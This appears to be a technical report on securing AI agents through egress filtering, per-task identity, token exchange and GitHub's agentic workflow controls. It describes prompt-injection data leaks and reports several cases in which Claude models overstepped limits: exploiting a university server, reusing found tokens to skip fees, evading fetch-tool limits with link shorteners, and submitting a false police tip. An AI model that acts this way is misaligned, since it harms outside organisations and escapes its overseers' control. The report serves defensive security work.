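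The policy can run in Audit mode, which lets the customer observe the agent's calls without blocking them, or in Enforced mode, which applies the rules. Three requests show how the modes differ. Imam uses the first two as tests. In one, the agent looks up a vendor at the approved vendor host, and in the other, it follows a link in a document to an unapproved upload site. In the third, harder case, text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to copy payment records into a message to the approved vendor host.

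| Request | Audit mode | Enforced mode |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor lookup at an approved host | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Upload to an unapproved host | Succeeds, but a reviewer can spot the destination | Blocked |
| Payment records sent to an approved host | Succeeds, and the destination looks normal | Succeeds, and the destination looks normal |

Audit mode is useful for finding out what an agent needs, but it doesn't block anything. A customer who sets the default to "deny" and forgets to turn off audit mode has a policy that looks strict but provides no protection. Imam recommends testing a call that should fail as well as one that should succeed, which would catch this mistake.

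The third request gets through because a list of approved hosts doesn't restrict what a message says or who can read it at the other end. Whether the request does any harm depends on the vendor system. If vendors can read messages there and the attacker is a registered vendor, the records reach the attacker through an approved destination.

Data can leak through the services that a filter permits, and the risk is greatest with services that anyone can join. Depot's sample rules for a software build permit Google's cloud storage, where anyone with an account can keep files. Namespace's example permits GitHub. In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the private data left through a public pull request on GitHub, so a filter that permits GitHub would not have stopped it. Blocking GitHub would have stopped the leak, but it would also have kept the agent from doing its job, which was to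 work on GitHub.

A Layer 7 filter can narrow the gap, for example by allowing only GET requests to a registry or only the company's URLs on a site. Even a GET request can carry some data in its URL, though. A proxy could also attach the company's credential to each request and reject any other, so the agent can't log in to a stranger's account on the same service. But if the company's own account can publish publicly, as in the Invariant Labs case, the remaining fix is to give that account fewer permissions.

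Foundry's egress policy reaches step 3. Imam describes it as a preview for development and evaluation that has no service guarantee and is not intended for production use. He also notes that Foundry separately permits the connections its own platform requires, so a "deny" default does not block every connection from the agent's environment.

### GitHub's package firewall

Almost every coding agent needs package registries, and some packages run code as soon as they are installed. An allowlist can permit or block a whole registry, but it can't separate safe packages from harmful ones.

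On 20 October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall, a service between the public registry and the machines that install packages, such as runners and coding agents. When a machine requests a package, the firewall checks the request against rules that a company's administrators have set. It can look for the package in GitHub's database of known malware and vulnerabilities. It can enforce a cooldown period, which holds back newly published versions to give researchers time to find malicious ones. It can also check whether a package's proof of origin is weaker than in earlier versions, a possible sign that somebody has taken over the maintainer's account.

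Administrators have to configure each runner or agent to send its package requests to the package firewall instead of the registry, because the firewall doesn't intercept network traffic. A machine without this setting still downloads straight from the registry, and so does a program that ignores it. An agent that can edit its package manager's configuration could also switch it back to the registry after the firewall refuses a version it tried to install, perhaps just to fix the failed install.

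A network rule can close this gap by blocking the public registry and permitting only the package firewall, so that packages have to pass through the firewall's inspection. On an ordinary GitHub-hosted runner, however, customers can't apply such a rule until the planned egress firewall is available, unless they use Azure private networking. The preview currently covers only npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and only customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan.

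### Anthropic's models on real websites

In 2026, Anthropic published several accounts of its own models reaching systems they should not have accessed. One of them, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The models were attacking targets because the tests required it, not because injected text had tricked them, and no filter blocked them from reaching real targets.

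To find these cases, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access, and found a fourth incident there. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of a connection, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up nothing else as serious. A complete log of outbound connections would have made at least the first step far easier, because Anthropic could have looked up which tests reached the internet instead of inferring it from the transcripts.

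The UK's AI Security Institute had a related problem, although it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

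Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less severe behaviour in more ordinary work. It groups the cases into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

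Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and couldn't reach a tool hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file a visitor requested, and used it to get the script's own source code. The model then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the configuration of a local government's online property map and used them to query the map's server directly. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee.

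The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms in general. Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

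Philadelphia police received the AI model's false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, just over ten weeks later, and informed the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that most of the cases came to light in a review of past transcripts that began in July. Anthropic looked for severe security incidents first and only later for milder ones like this. The slow discovery suggests that no safeguard at the time raised an alarm when a model submitted a form to a stranger's website.

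Egress rules would have helped in only some of these cases. No allowlist could have covered random web pages, but a Layer 7 rule that allowed GET requests and blocked POST requests would probably have stopped the police tip, since most forms of that type use POST. Such a rule would also break many legitimate searches and logins, so it suits an agent that only needs to read. A strict allowlist might have kept Claude away from the server behind the property map, if that server had a different hostname from the map's public page. The university case is harder because the task called for a tool on the university's own systems, which an allowlist would probably have included. It resembles the invoice agent's third request, except that the damage was to the approved host.

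The link-shortening cases show why a filter's location matters. A check inside a fetching tool may test only the address the model supplies, and a short link hides where the request will end up. A filter on the network can still block the request, because following the link opens a new connection to the real destination.

Anthropic responded to its October findings by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. According to Bot Mutiny, the company acknowledged that training models to behave well is not yet enough by itself, and it has built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. These tools may still miss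 new cases.

Rijo notes that the report gives neither the number of times these behaviours occurred nor the share of runs affected, and that all the findings come from Anthropic itself. The cases could be a handful among millions of uneventful runs, but even a very low rate would matter for a widely used agent. Anthropic is also better placed than almost any customer to supervise Claude. It could disconnect its tests while it worked on the problem, whereas a business that uses agents to check invoices or answer customers has to keep at least some connections open.

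## Giving agents their own identity and narrow permissions

An egress policy limits which services an agent can contact, and the agent's credential determines what it can do once connected. If the bug-fixing agent uses its developer's login, the code host will let it do nearly everything the developer can, including reading repositories unrelated to the bug.

Cloud platforms check who sent each request (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to make it (authorization). They have separate methods for people and programs, and an agent using someone else's login doesn't fit either.

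### Sessions for people, roles for programs

A person signs in with a password or passkey, often with a second factor such as a code on a phone. The platform then starts a session and issues a token, a string of characters that the person's browser or command-line tool attaches to later requests as proof of the sign-in. A session can last for hours or weeks, and during that time the platform mostly treats requests with that token as coming from the person who signed in.

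A program that runs on its own, which cloud engineers call a workload, has nobody to type a password. The older approach is to store a long-lived key in a file, but anyone who copies the file can use the key. Cloud providers now prefer to attach an identity to the machine or container the program runs in. Google Cloud calls this identity a service account, and Azure calls it a managed identity. AWS usually uses a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can "assume" to receive temporary credentials. AWS requires every caller to authenticate as the account's root user, as a named user or by assuming a role.

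SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying workloads across different clouds. Software on the machine checks facts that a process can't easily fake, such as which container image it came from and which account started it. If the facts match a registered entry, the process receives a short-lived certificate with a structured name, which might identify it as the payments service in production. Other services can verify the certificate, and nobody has to store a secret in the program beforehand.

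An agent that uses a developer's login gets the developer's permissions without the developer's judgment. Two-factor authentication helps little, since it shows only that the developer was present at sign-in, which may have been days earlier. Treating the agent as a software workload doesn't quite work either, because a reviewer can't tell from its code what access it will need.

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service for storing code, tracking work and running builds. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that prompt injections hidden there could manipulate a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with a developer's permissions. The attack doesn't require a stolen password, because the developer is allowed to read the data and the service therefore allows the request.

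Giving the agent its own identity, with access to only one project, would have kept data in the developer's other projects out of reach. The hidden text would still have been there, and data in the same project would still have been exposed.

### One identity per agent or per task

Suppose a company runs one bug-fixing agent for 25 developers who maintain 40 repositories. A per-agent identity gives the agent its own account. But the account needs access to all 40 repositories, because the agent will eventually work on each of them. An attacker who files a malicious issue in one repository could therefore use the agent to reach the other 39.

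With a per-task identity, the same agent could access only the repository with the bug, and only until that run ended. NHIMG's *Bedrock agent actions need scoped identity not shared credentials* argues for this approach for agents on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It names shared credentials, persistent access and weak attribution as the main ways access control fails, and says control has to move from the user's login to authorization for each task.

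Giving each agent its own identity is still worthwhile. An administrator can then list the company's agents and disable one without locking out the developer it works for. The company can also issue per-task credentials to each identity.

### Exchanging the developer's token

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access someone's account. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension called RFC 8693. It lets a program exchange one token for another at an authorization server, which issues tokens for a group of services.

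For the bug-fixing agent, an exchange could work as follows:

1. The developer signs in and assigns the bug. A launcher, meaning a trusted program outside the agent's sandbox, receives a token for the developer. This is the subject token, which identifies the person whose authority the agent will use.
2. The launcher gets another token that identifies the agent, for example from the cloud's workload identity system. This is the actor token.
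3. The launcher sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also specifies an audience, which is the service where the new token should work, and a scope, which lists the permitted actions.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that its rules let this agent act for this developer. The developer's token can include a "may act" field that identifies who may do so. The server can refuse the request or grant a narrower scope.
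5. The server returns a new token and sets its expiry time. RFC 8693 has no field in which the launcher could request a particular lifetime.
6. The launcher passes on only the new token, preferably to a proxy that attaches it to the agent's requests. The code host checks the token each time.

The new token would contain these fields:

| Field | Value for the bug-fixing agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
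| Subject | The developer | Identifies whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The bug-fixing agent, run 4127 | Distinguishes the agent from the developer |
| Scope | Read issues, read one repository, open a pull request | Limits what the agent can do |
| Audience | The code host | Tells other services to reject the token |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

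RFC 8693 has no standard field for the task, so in this example the run number is part of the actor's name. The actor token is also optional. If the request leaves it out, the server can issue a token that looks just like the developer's own, which the standard calls impersonation. Including an actor token lets the server issue a token that identifies both the developer and the agent, which the standard calls delegation. A company that wants to distinguish its agents from its staff, including in its audit logs, therefore has to require delegation.

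The scope can be only as narrow as the service allows. GitHub doesn't use this exchange for its app tokens, but an app can similarly request a token that covers selected repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. The app generally can't restrict the token to one folder of a repository, so a company that wants to hide the other folders has to do so in the sandbox.

The launcher must keep the developer's original token away from the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent's output could make the agent use that token instead of the narrower one.

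### How much a short lifetime helps

A token valid for 90 days lasts 8,640 times as long as one valid for 15 minutes. If a copy leaks at a random moment, the 90-day token has 45 days left on average, and the 15-minute token has seven and a half minutes. If somebody finds the copy in a log file a day after the leak, the 15-minute token will have expired, but the 90-day token still has an 89 in 90 chance of working, assuming nobody has revoked it.

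A short lifetime mostly protects against someone who steals a token and uses it later. The short-lived token is not 8,640 times safer, because an agent that follows injected text misuses its token immediately, and copying a private repository may take only seconds.

Many tasks also take longer than 15 minutes, so something has to renew the token. If the agent holds a renewal credential that lasts 90 days, an attacker can steal that instead, which removes most of the benefit of a short-lived token. It is better for the launcher to renew the token and stop renewing it when the task ends. Even then, a hijacked agent keeps its access until somebody notices or the task finishes.

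Binding the token to a cryptographic key also protects it, because the service then accepts the token only from a sender that can prove it holds the key. A thief who copies the token from a log can't use it, although one who controls the agent's machine may be able to use the key there.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the bug-fixing agent asks a second agent to write tests. Handing over its own token is simplest, but then the code host can't tell the two agents apart, and the test writer gets permission to open pull requests, which it doesn't need.

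With token exchange, the launcher presents the bug-fixing agent's token as the subject token and the test writer's credential as the actor token. The server issues a new token that still has the developer as its subject. Its actor field identifies the test writer and contains a nested actor field for the bug-fixing agent. If the test writer delegates further, the server can add another level of nesting.

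Under RFC 8693, a service should decide whether to allow a request based on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The nested fields, which list earlier actors, are for information only. A code host that follows the standard therefore wouldn't refuse a request just because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the delegation chain. The authorization server has to enforce any such restriction when it issues the token.

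The standard also doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. Ideally, the test writer would get only permissions that the developer has, that the bug-fixing agent received for this task, and that the company allows the test writer to use. The company has to configure the server to apply all three limits. If the test writer instead uses a powerful account of its own, it becomes a confused deputy, and the bug-fixing agent can use it to do things that the bug-fixing agent's own token doesn't allow.

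Chains are harder to maintain across organizations, because the second organization's server has to trust the first one's tokens. Support is limited even within one cloud. AWS's AgentCore platform has a gateway between agents and their tools. When a request passes through the gateway to an agent and then back through the gateway to another tool, the platform automatically carries the original caller's identity along. AWS supports this only within a single account and region. Many large companies deliberately divide their work among several accounts, so a chain of agents could easily span more than one.

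### What the large clouds offer

AWS made AgentCore generally available in October 2025, including a service called AgentCore Identity. AWS's launch article, which appears in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, says each agent receives a unique identity that administrators can manage centrally, and contrasts this with "applications masquerading as users". The service checks which users and applications may call an agent. It also stores the tokens an agent needs for outside services in a vault, so developers don't have to put them in the agent's code.

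Inside AWS, an AgentCore agent works under an execution role. According to AWS, the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does, and the customer can't use the runtime's settings to narrow them for a single invocation. But an agent can call AWS's token service to get temporary credentials with a "session policy", which can remove permissions from a role but not add any. These credentials last at least 15 minutes.

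This comes close to per-task identity. But if the agent's own process makes the call, that process still has the wider execution role, and an attacker who can run code in it could use that role instead of the narrower credentials. To prevent this, the customer needs a separate program that holds the wider role and gives the agent only the narrower credentials.

AWS's guidance treats this as work for customers and describes several levels of maturity. At the second level, "Emerging", each agent has a dedicated role and initial least-privilege policies, "although drift is common". Short-lived credentials with session policies come only at the third level, along with AgentCore Identity and organization-wide rules that help prevent agents from assuming roles meant for people.

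On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS previewed a broader service called IAM for agents. IAM (identity and access management) is AWS's permission system. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), which draws partly on IT Pro's coverage of the keynote, reports that every agent and sub-agent will receive a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Separate identities for sub-agents would help with delegation, since the bug fixer and the test writer would no longer have to share a role. But AWS has not given a price or general availability date, and it is unclear how the new identities will relate to existing roles. KBY Technologies advises customers to treat any design that depends on the service as provisional.

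An agent's permissions should be limited to what its task requires, which is usually far less than the person it works for can access. AWS says each agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", which is a sensible but loose upper limit. The agent in the Azure DevOps case would have complied with it, since the developer had permission to read everything the agent could reach.

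Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, part of its Entra identity service, in preview in May 2025. An administrator or developer creates a "blueprint" for a type of agent, and each agent made from it has its own identity but no password or key. The blueprint holds the credential and uses it to get tokens for the agents. This makes a thousand similar agents manageable, but anyone who steals the credential can get tokens for every agent based on that blueprint. An agent can work under its own permissions or on behalf of a signed-in user, in which case the token can identify both. Microsoft's access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, even if the task ends sooner.

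In late 2025, Google Cloud began previewing a feature that gives each agent deployed on its managed agent platform its own identity with a SPIFFE name. Administrators can name that identity directly in access rules. Unlike a Google service account, which many programs can share and for which customers can create long-lived keys, an agent identity belongs to one agent and has no such keys. Google also binds the agent's tokens to a certificate, so a copied token should fail elsewhere.

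| Service | What it identifies | How it relates to the user | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Identity (AWS) | Each agent | Stores tokens for services the user has authorized | Generally available, October 2025 |
| IAM for agents (AWS) | Each agent and sub-agent | Aims to give the agent no more access than the user | Preview, December 2026 |
| Entra Agent ID (Microsoft) | Each agent made from a blueprint | Tokens can identify both user and agent | Entered preview, May 2025 |
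| Agent identity (Google Cloud) | Each deployed agent | The user's authorization is separate | Entered preview, late 2025 |

On the readiness scale, per-agent identity is at step 4 on AWS and at least step 3 on Microsoft's and Google's platforms. Per-task identity is mostly at step 2. The token services exist, but the customer has to decide which permissions each task needs, write the launcher and keep the wider credentials away from the agent.

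### Standards for agent identity

MCP's authorization rules, which its maintainers revised substantially in June 2025, build on OAuth. When an agent's application connects to a remote MCP server, it requests a token for that server. The server must reject tokens issued for other servers, which stops a token for a calendar server from working on a payroll server. The server also may not forward the application's token to another service. If it needs to call GitHub, it must get a separate token.

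Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and the OAuth rules don't apply to servers that run as local programs. These servers typically take credentials from their environment, often a long-lived key that the user has pasted into a settings file. The rules provide for identifying the user and the client application but don't require a separate identity for each task. They wouldn't have stopped Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's MCP server, because the agent used a valid token at the service the token was meant for.

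The IETF's OAuth working group is drafting "transaction tokens" for requests that pass through many internal services. When a request enters a company's systems, a dedicated service exchanges the outside token for a short-lived signed one that records who made the request, its purpose, and details that should not change along the way. Each internal service passes the token on and can check its own part of the work against it. If a request began as "fix bug 212", an attacker who had compromised an internal service could not easily turn it into a request to export the customer database. Another proposal adds fields to these tokens for the agent and the person or system that started it.

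Other IETF drafts deal with agents directly. One from 2026 treats an agent as a workload and combines SPIFFE-style identities with OAuth instead of inventing a new protocol. Another extends the OAuth consent screen so a user can approve a specific agent as well as the application it belongs to. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence doesn't mean cloud vendors have agreed to adopt it.

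NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to their agents, and asked for comments. Vendors were already selling agent identity products, but some of the centre's questions were quite basic. It asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company can grant the least necessary privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do.

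### The internal AI tool at Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, partly by using one of the company's AI tools. The title of AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the amount in Singapore dollars. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) is based on Binance's account of the theft. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attacker used that computer to access an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two engineers on the team that handled Binance's wallets. One of those two computers held a token with permission to deploy containers. Nine days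 later, the attacker logged on to the other, used credentials stolen from the first, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. Within about four minutes, five internet-connected wallets had sent the attacker 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

The tool therefore gave the attacker a path from one engineer's computer to two more sensitive ones. Muncaster doesn't explain which permissions made this possible, or whether the tool was an agent that chose its own actions. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance co-CEO Yi He said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push. According to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), she said the theft might be linked to overly broad access Binance granted when introducing internal AI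 tools, but that the final technical cause was not yet established. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

The AI tool was only one of the weaknesses in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal called the rest of the attack conventional and listed an "over-broad deployment permission" among its steps. Ordinary least privilege might have stopped the theft at that step, regardless of what the AI tool could access.

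A 15-minute lifetime for the deployment token would have offered limited protection, because the attacker controlled the machine that held it and might have waited for a new one. Binding the token to that machine would have helped more, because the attacker used the stolen credentials from a different engineer's computer. It could still have failed if the attacker had returned to the first machine. Requiring independent approval for changes to the wallet system would probably have been a stronger barrier.

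### Whether ordinary workload identity is enough

Some engineers think agents need no new kind of identity because an agent is a running program, and SPIFFE and cloud roles already identify programs well. They argue that a second system would give administrators more accounts to manage and more settings to get wrong. KBY Technologies takes a similar view of AWS's announcements, pointing out that an agent under a broad role inherits the role's permissions "whatever label its identity carries".

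This seems largely right for authentication. A service can verify an agent's certificate the way it verifies any other program's, and language models don't require new cryptography. Ordinary workload identity may also be enough for an agent with one narrow job. The invoice agent in Microsoft Foundry always reads the same payment records and contacts the same two services, so a reviewer can write a suitable role for it once.

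The argument is weaker for authorization when an agent does varied work for many people. A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might receive, and it doesn't identify the person behind a request. SPIFFE can confirm that the approved agent software is running, but that software may fix a spelling error in one task and change the payment system in the next. If several sub-agents run in one process, they may also share a certificate.

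These gaps require better use of existing standards more than new ones, since token exchange can add the person, the task and a short expiry to an ordinary workload identity. The difficulty is deciding the scope of the permissions. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, telling a re:Invent audience that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions". But somebody still has to translate "fix this bug" into permissions before the agent has found the cause.

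A company could use fixed permission templates, such as "read one repository and open a pull request", which work well for common tasks. A model could also propose a scope for each task, but if it reads the public issue first, the issue's author can influence the proposal. If scopes are too tight, the agent will keep asking for more, and users who approve requests out of habit will probably approve these too. Templates with occasional exceptions are likely the best compromise for now. Someone who can see what the new permission covers should approve each exception.

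### Misusing a valid permission

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a perfect per-task token. The token identifies the agent and the developer, works only at the code host, covers one private repository and one public one, and expires in 15 minutes. A malicious issue can still lead the agent to copy the private code into a public pull request. The code host will allow this because the token permits reading from the private repository and writing to the public one.

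One remedy is to give each agent its own token. An agent that reads the public issue could write a short bug description without any access to private code, and another could work on the private code without permission to publish. The description might still contain the injected text, so the second agent could still be hijacked, but it would have no direct way to publish what it read. The drawback is that somebody has to check the finished fix and publish it.

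Another approach is to check each action as well as the identity behind it. AWS released a preview of such a control in December 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) explains that the AgentCore gateway intercepts every tool call and checks it against rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. Teams can write the rules in plain English and have them converted to Cedar automatically. The checks run outside the agent's code, according to Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), so rewriting that code wouldn't disable them.

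AgentCore's gateway can also apply "temporal" policies, which depend on what has already happened in a session. A company could try to write a rule that forbids public pull requests once the agent has read a private repository. This would address the dangerous combination that Willison describes without banning either action on its own. But it would also block a legitimate public fix by an agent that had to read private code, so a person would need a way to grant exceptions. The gateway can only check calls that pass through it, so an agent with a shell and a separate GitHub credential could still open the pull request.

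*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes a preview AWS service that uses automated reasoning to look for gaps and conflicts in a customer's rules, including combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action. The service can only be as good as the policies the customer supplies. A rule that forbids sharing customer data is easy to write, but a machine that enforces it has to recognize customer data in ordinary prose.

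## Running agents inside build and deployment pipelines

A build pipeline is a risky place to run an agent. Pipelines often start automatically, sometimes because a stranger posted something, and usually nobody watches them run. Many also hold the credentials for publishing a company's software, so an attacker who hijacks an agent there may be able to reach everyone who installs that software.

### How a workflow runs

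GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, runs workflows. A workflow is a YAML configuration file in a repository that lists jobs and the events that trigger them, such as a code change, a new comment or a set time of day. When one of these events occurs, GitHub sends each job to a runner, which usually exists only for that job.

The runner may receive valuable material, including the repository's contents, issues and pull requests, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). GitHub stores most of these credentials as encrypted "secrets" and passes them to the jobs that reference them. It also issues each job a temporary token for the repository, and the workflow file sets whether that token allows writing or only reading.

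Jobs also run other people's code, in the form of reusable steps called "actions". A release workflow might use one action to download the source, another to install a compiler and a third to upload the finished package, each written by a different author. They all run on the same machine, and each step can generally read what earlier steps left behind.

This is the shared trust domain from the start of the report. GitHub describes it as a feature for fixed automation, because broad access makes steps fast and easy to combine. It has always been somewhat dangerous, since one malicious action can steal everything on the runner, but that action is code that somebody chose to include and could have reviewed.

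An agent can act on text that nobody chose to give it. If a team adds a coding agent to an ordinary workflow, the agent can read the tokens and keys stored in environment variables and configuration files, as can every other process on the runner. A hijacked agent could find them with ordinary shell commands.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source project that splits this trust domain into parts. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed it with Microsoft Research and a Microsoft Azure team (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub released a public preview in June for work such as sorting issues, investigating failed builds and updating documentation (GitHub, 2026). The project is meant to run alongside conventional pipelines, which remain the better choice for building and releasing software.

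The user writes a Markdown file, which is plain text with light formatting. A block of settings at the top specifies the trigger, permissions, network access and permitted writes. The text below describes the task in ordinary English. A compiler turns the settings into a standard GitHub workflow.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings, permits only approved expressions and replaces the version names of third-party actions with identifiers for exact code. Strict mode, which is on by default, also rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcards in the list of permitted internet domains. The English instructions are not compiled. GitHub says that an author can edit them and the new text takes effect on the next run, whereas a change to the settings requires recompiling. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore change the agent's instructions,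 but not the restrictions on it, without producing a new compiled workflow for a reviewer to inspect.

When an event triggers the workflow, a preliminary job checks whether the person behind it has a suitable role. The job also cleans the text of the issue or comment by disabling mentions that would notify other users, removing links to unapproved sites, stripping control characters and cutting anything over half a megabyte. This prevents some tricks that depend on formatting, but an instruction in ordinary English passes through unchanged.

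The agent then starts in its own container on the runner. Coding agents need compilers and other tools that GitHub has already installed on the runner, and copying them all into the container would be slow, so GitHub mounts the runner's file system inside the container as read-only. It also covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can use the tools but can't see what is in the covered folders or change most of the other files.

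Three trusted containers sit between the agent and everything else:

- The firewall container forces the agent's web traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. The setup program gives up its power to change the network rules before it launches the agent.
- The API proxy holds the credential for the language model. The agent sends its model requests to this proxy, which forwards them to the model's provider, so the credential never enters the agent's container.
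- The MCP gateway starts the agent's tool servers in separate containers and holds their credentials. One of these is GitHub's own server, through which the agent reads issues and code.

GitHub warns that the API proxy does not authenticate arbitrary code inside the agent's container. As with Copilot's credential proxy, a malicious program in the container couldn't steal the credential but could presumably still use it, in this case to run up the customer's model bill.

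This firewall is already available, unlike the one GitHub plans for all its runners, but it runs on the same virtual machine as the agent. It should hold against an agent confined to its container, but not against an attacker who escapes the container. GitHub acknowledges that if this lowest layer fails, the higher layers may fail too.

### Safe outputs and threat detection

The agent has only read access to the repository. To open a pull request or post a comment, it calls a tool that writes the request to a file. GitHub calls this mechanism "safe outputs", and it is the most developed example of staged writes among the controls covered so far.

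When the agent finishes, the workflow uploads the file of requests. A threat-detection job downloads this file, the proposed code changes and the original instructions. The job then runs a second AI agent, by default on the same engine as the first, and prompts it to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. The job has no write access and returns either pass or fail. If it returns fail, the workflow stops without making any of the requested changes.

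If the verdict is pass, further jobs with write permission apply the changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires each job to have only the permissions its task needs, so a job that creates issues can't also change code. These jobs also enforce the author's limits and clean the text of titles, descriptions and comments.

Most of the controls in this design would hold even if an attacker had written every word the model produced. For example, if the limit is three pull requests, the program blocks a fourth regardless of what the agent writes. Threat detection can't be relied on to hold in the same way, because it uses a language model to judge whether material looks suspicious, and the attacker may have influenced that material. It is still useful as an extra check, and authors can add conventional scanners that search for credentials or known code flaws.

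### A run limited to three pull requests

Suppose a workflow runs an agent every night to investigate failing tests and propose fixes. The workflow's author lets the agent open at most three pull requests and make no other writes. One night the agent reads a hostile web page on an approved domain and follows the instructions in it.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Open three pull requests with ordinary fixes | A separate job opens them after threat detection passes |
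| Open a fourth | The limit prevents it |
| Comment on every open issue | The agent has no tool for this, because the author didn't permit comments |
| Put a link to an unapproved site in a description | The cleaning step removes the address |
| Hide a backdoor in one of the three fixes | Threat detection may notice and block all three; otherwise the pull request opens |

The limit prevents a flood of pull requests but doesn't check whether a change is good. GitHub's specification describes the remaining risk as output that seems legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for the context. A backdoor in a pull request does no harm until somebody merges it, so protection depends on careful review, which is much easier with three pull requests a night than with 30.

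The limit also applies per run. A nightly workflow can produce at most 21 pull requests a week, but one that runs whenever somebody opens an issue could produce 300 from 100 issues. An author who lets strangers trigger a workflow therefore also needs to limit how often it runs.

Workflow authors can narrow the output further. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* covers settings that make each pull request a draft, direct it to a particular branch, or remove files that match a pattern from the proposed change. Removing files this way could keep an agent from modifying the pipeline's own workflow files. A preview mode also shows what a run would do without making the changes.

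Human approval is optional. An author can make the write jobs wait until a named reviewer approves them, and GitHub's infrastructure enforces the wait, so the agent can't skip it. By default, an agent's request to publish a comment only has to pass the limits and automated checks. Relying on these alone is usually fine for a pull request, because a person will look at it before merging, but a public comment takes effect as soon as it appears.

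### Filtering what the agent reads

Safe outputs restrict what leaves the agent, and integrity filtering restricts what reaches it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how the filter ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch |
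| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

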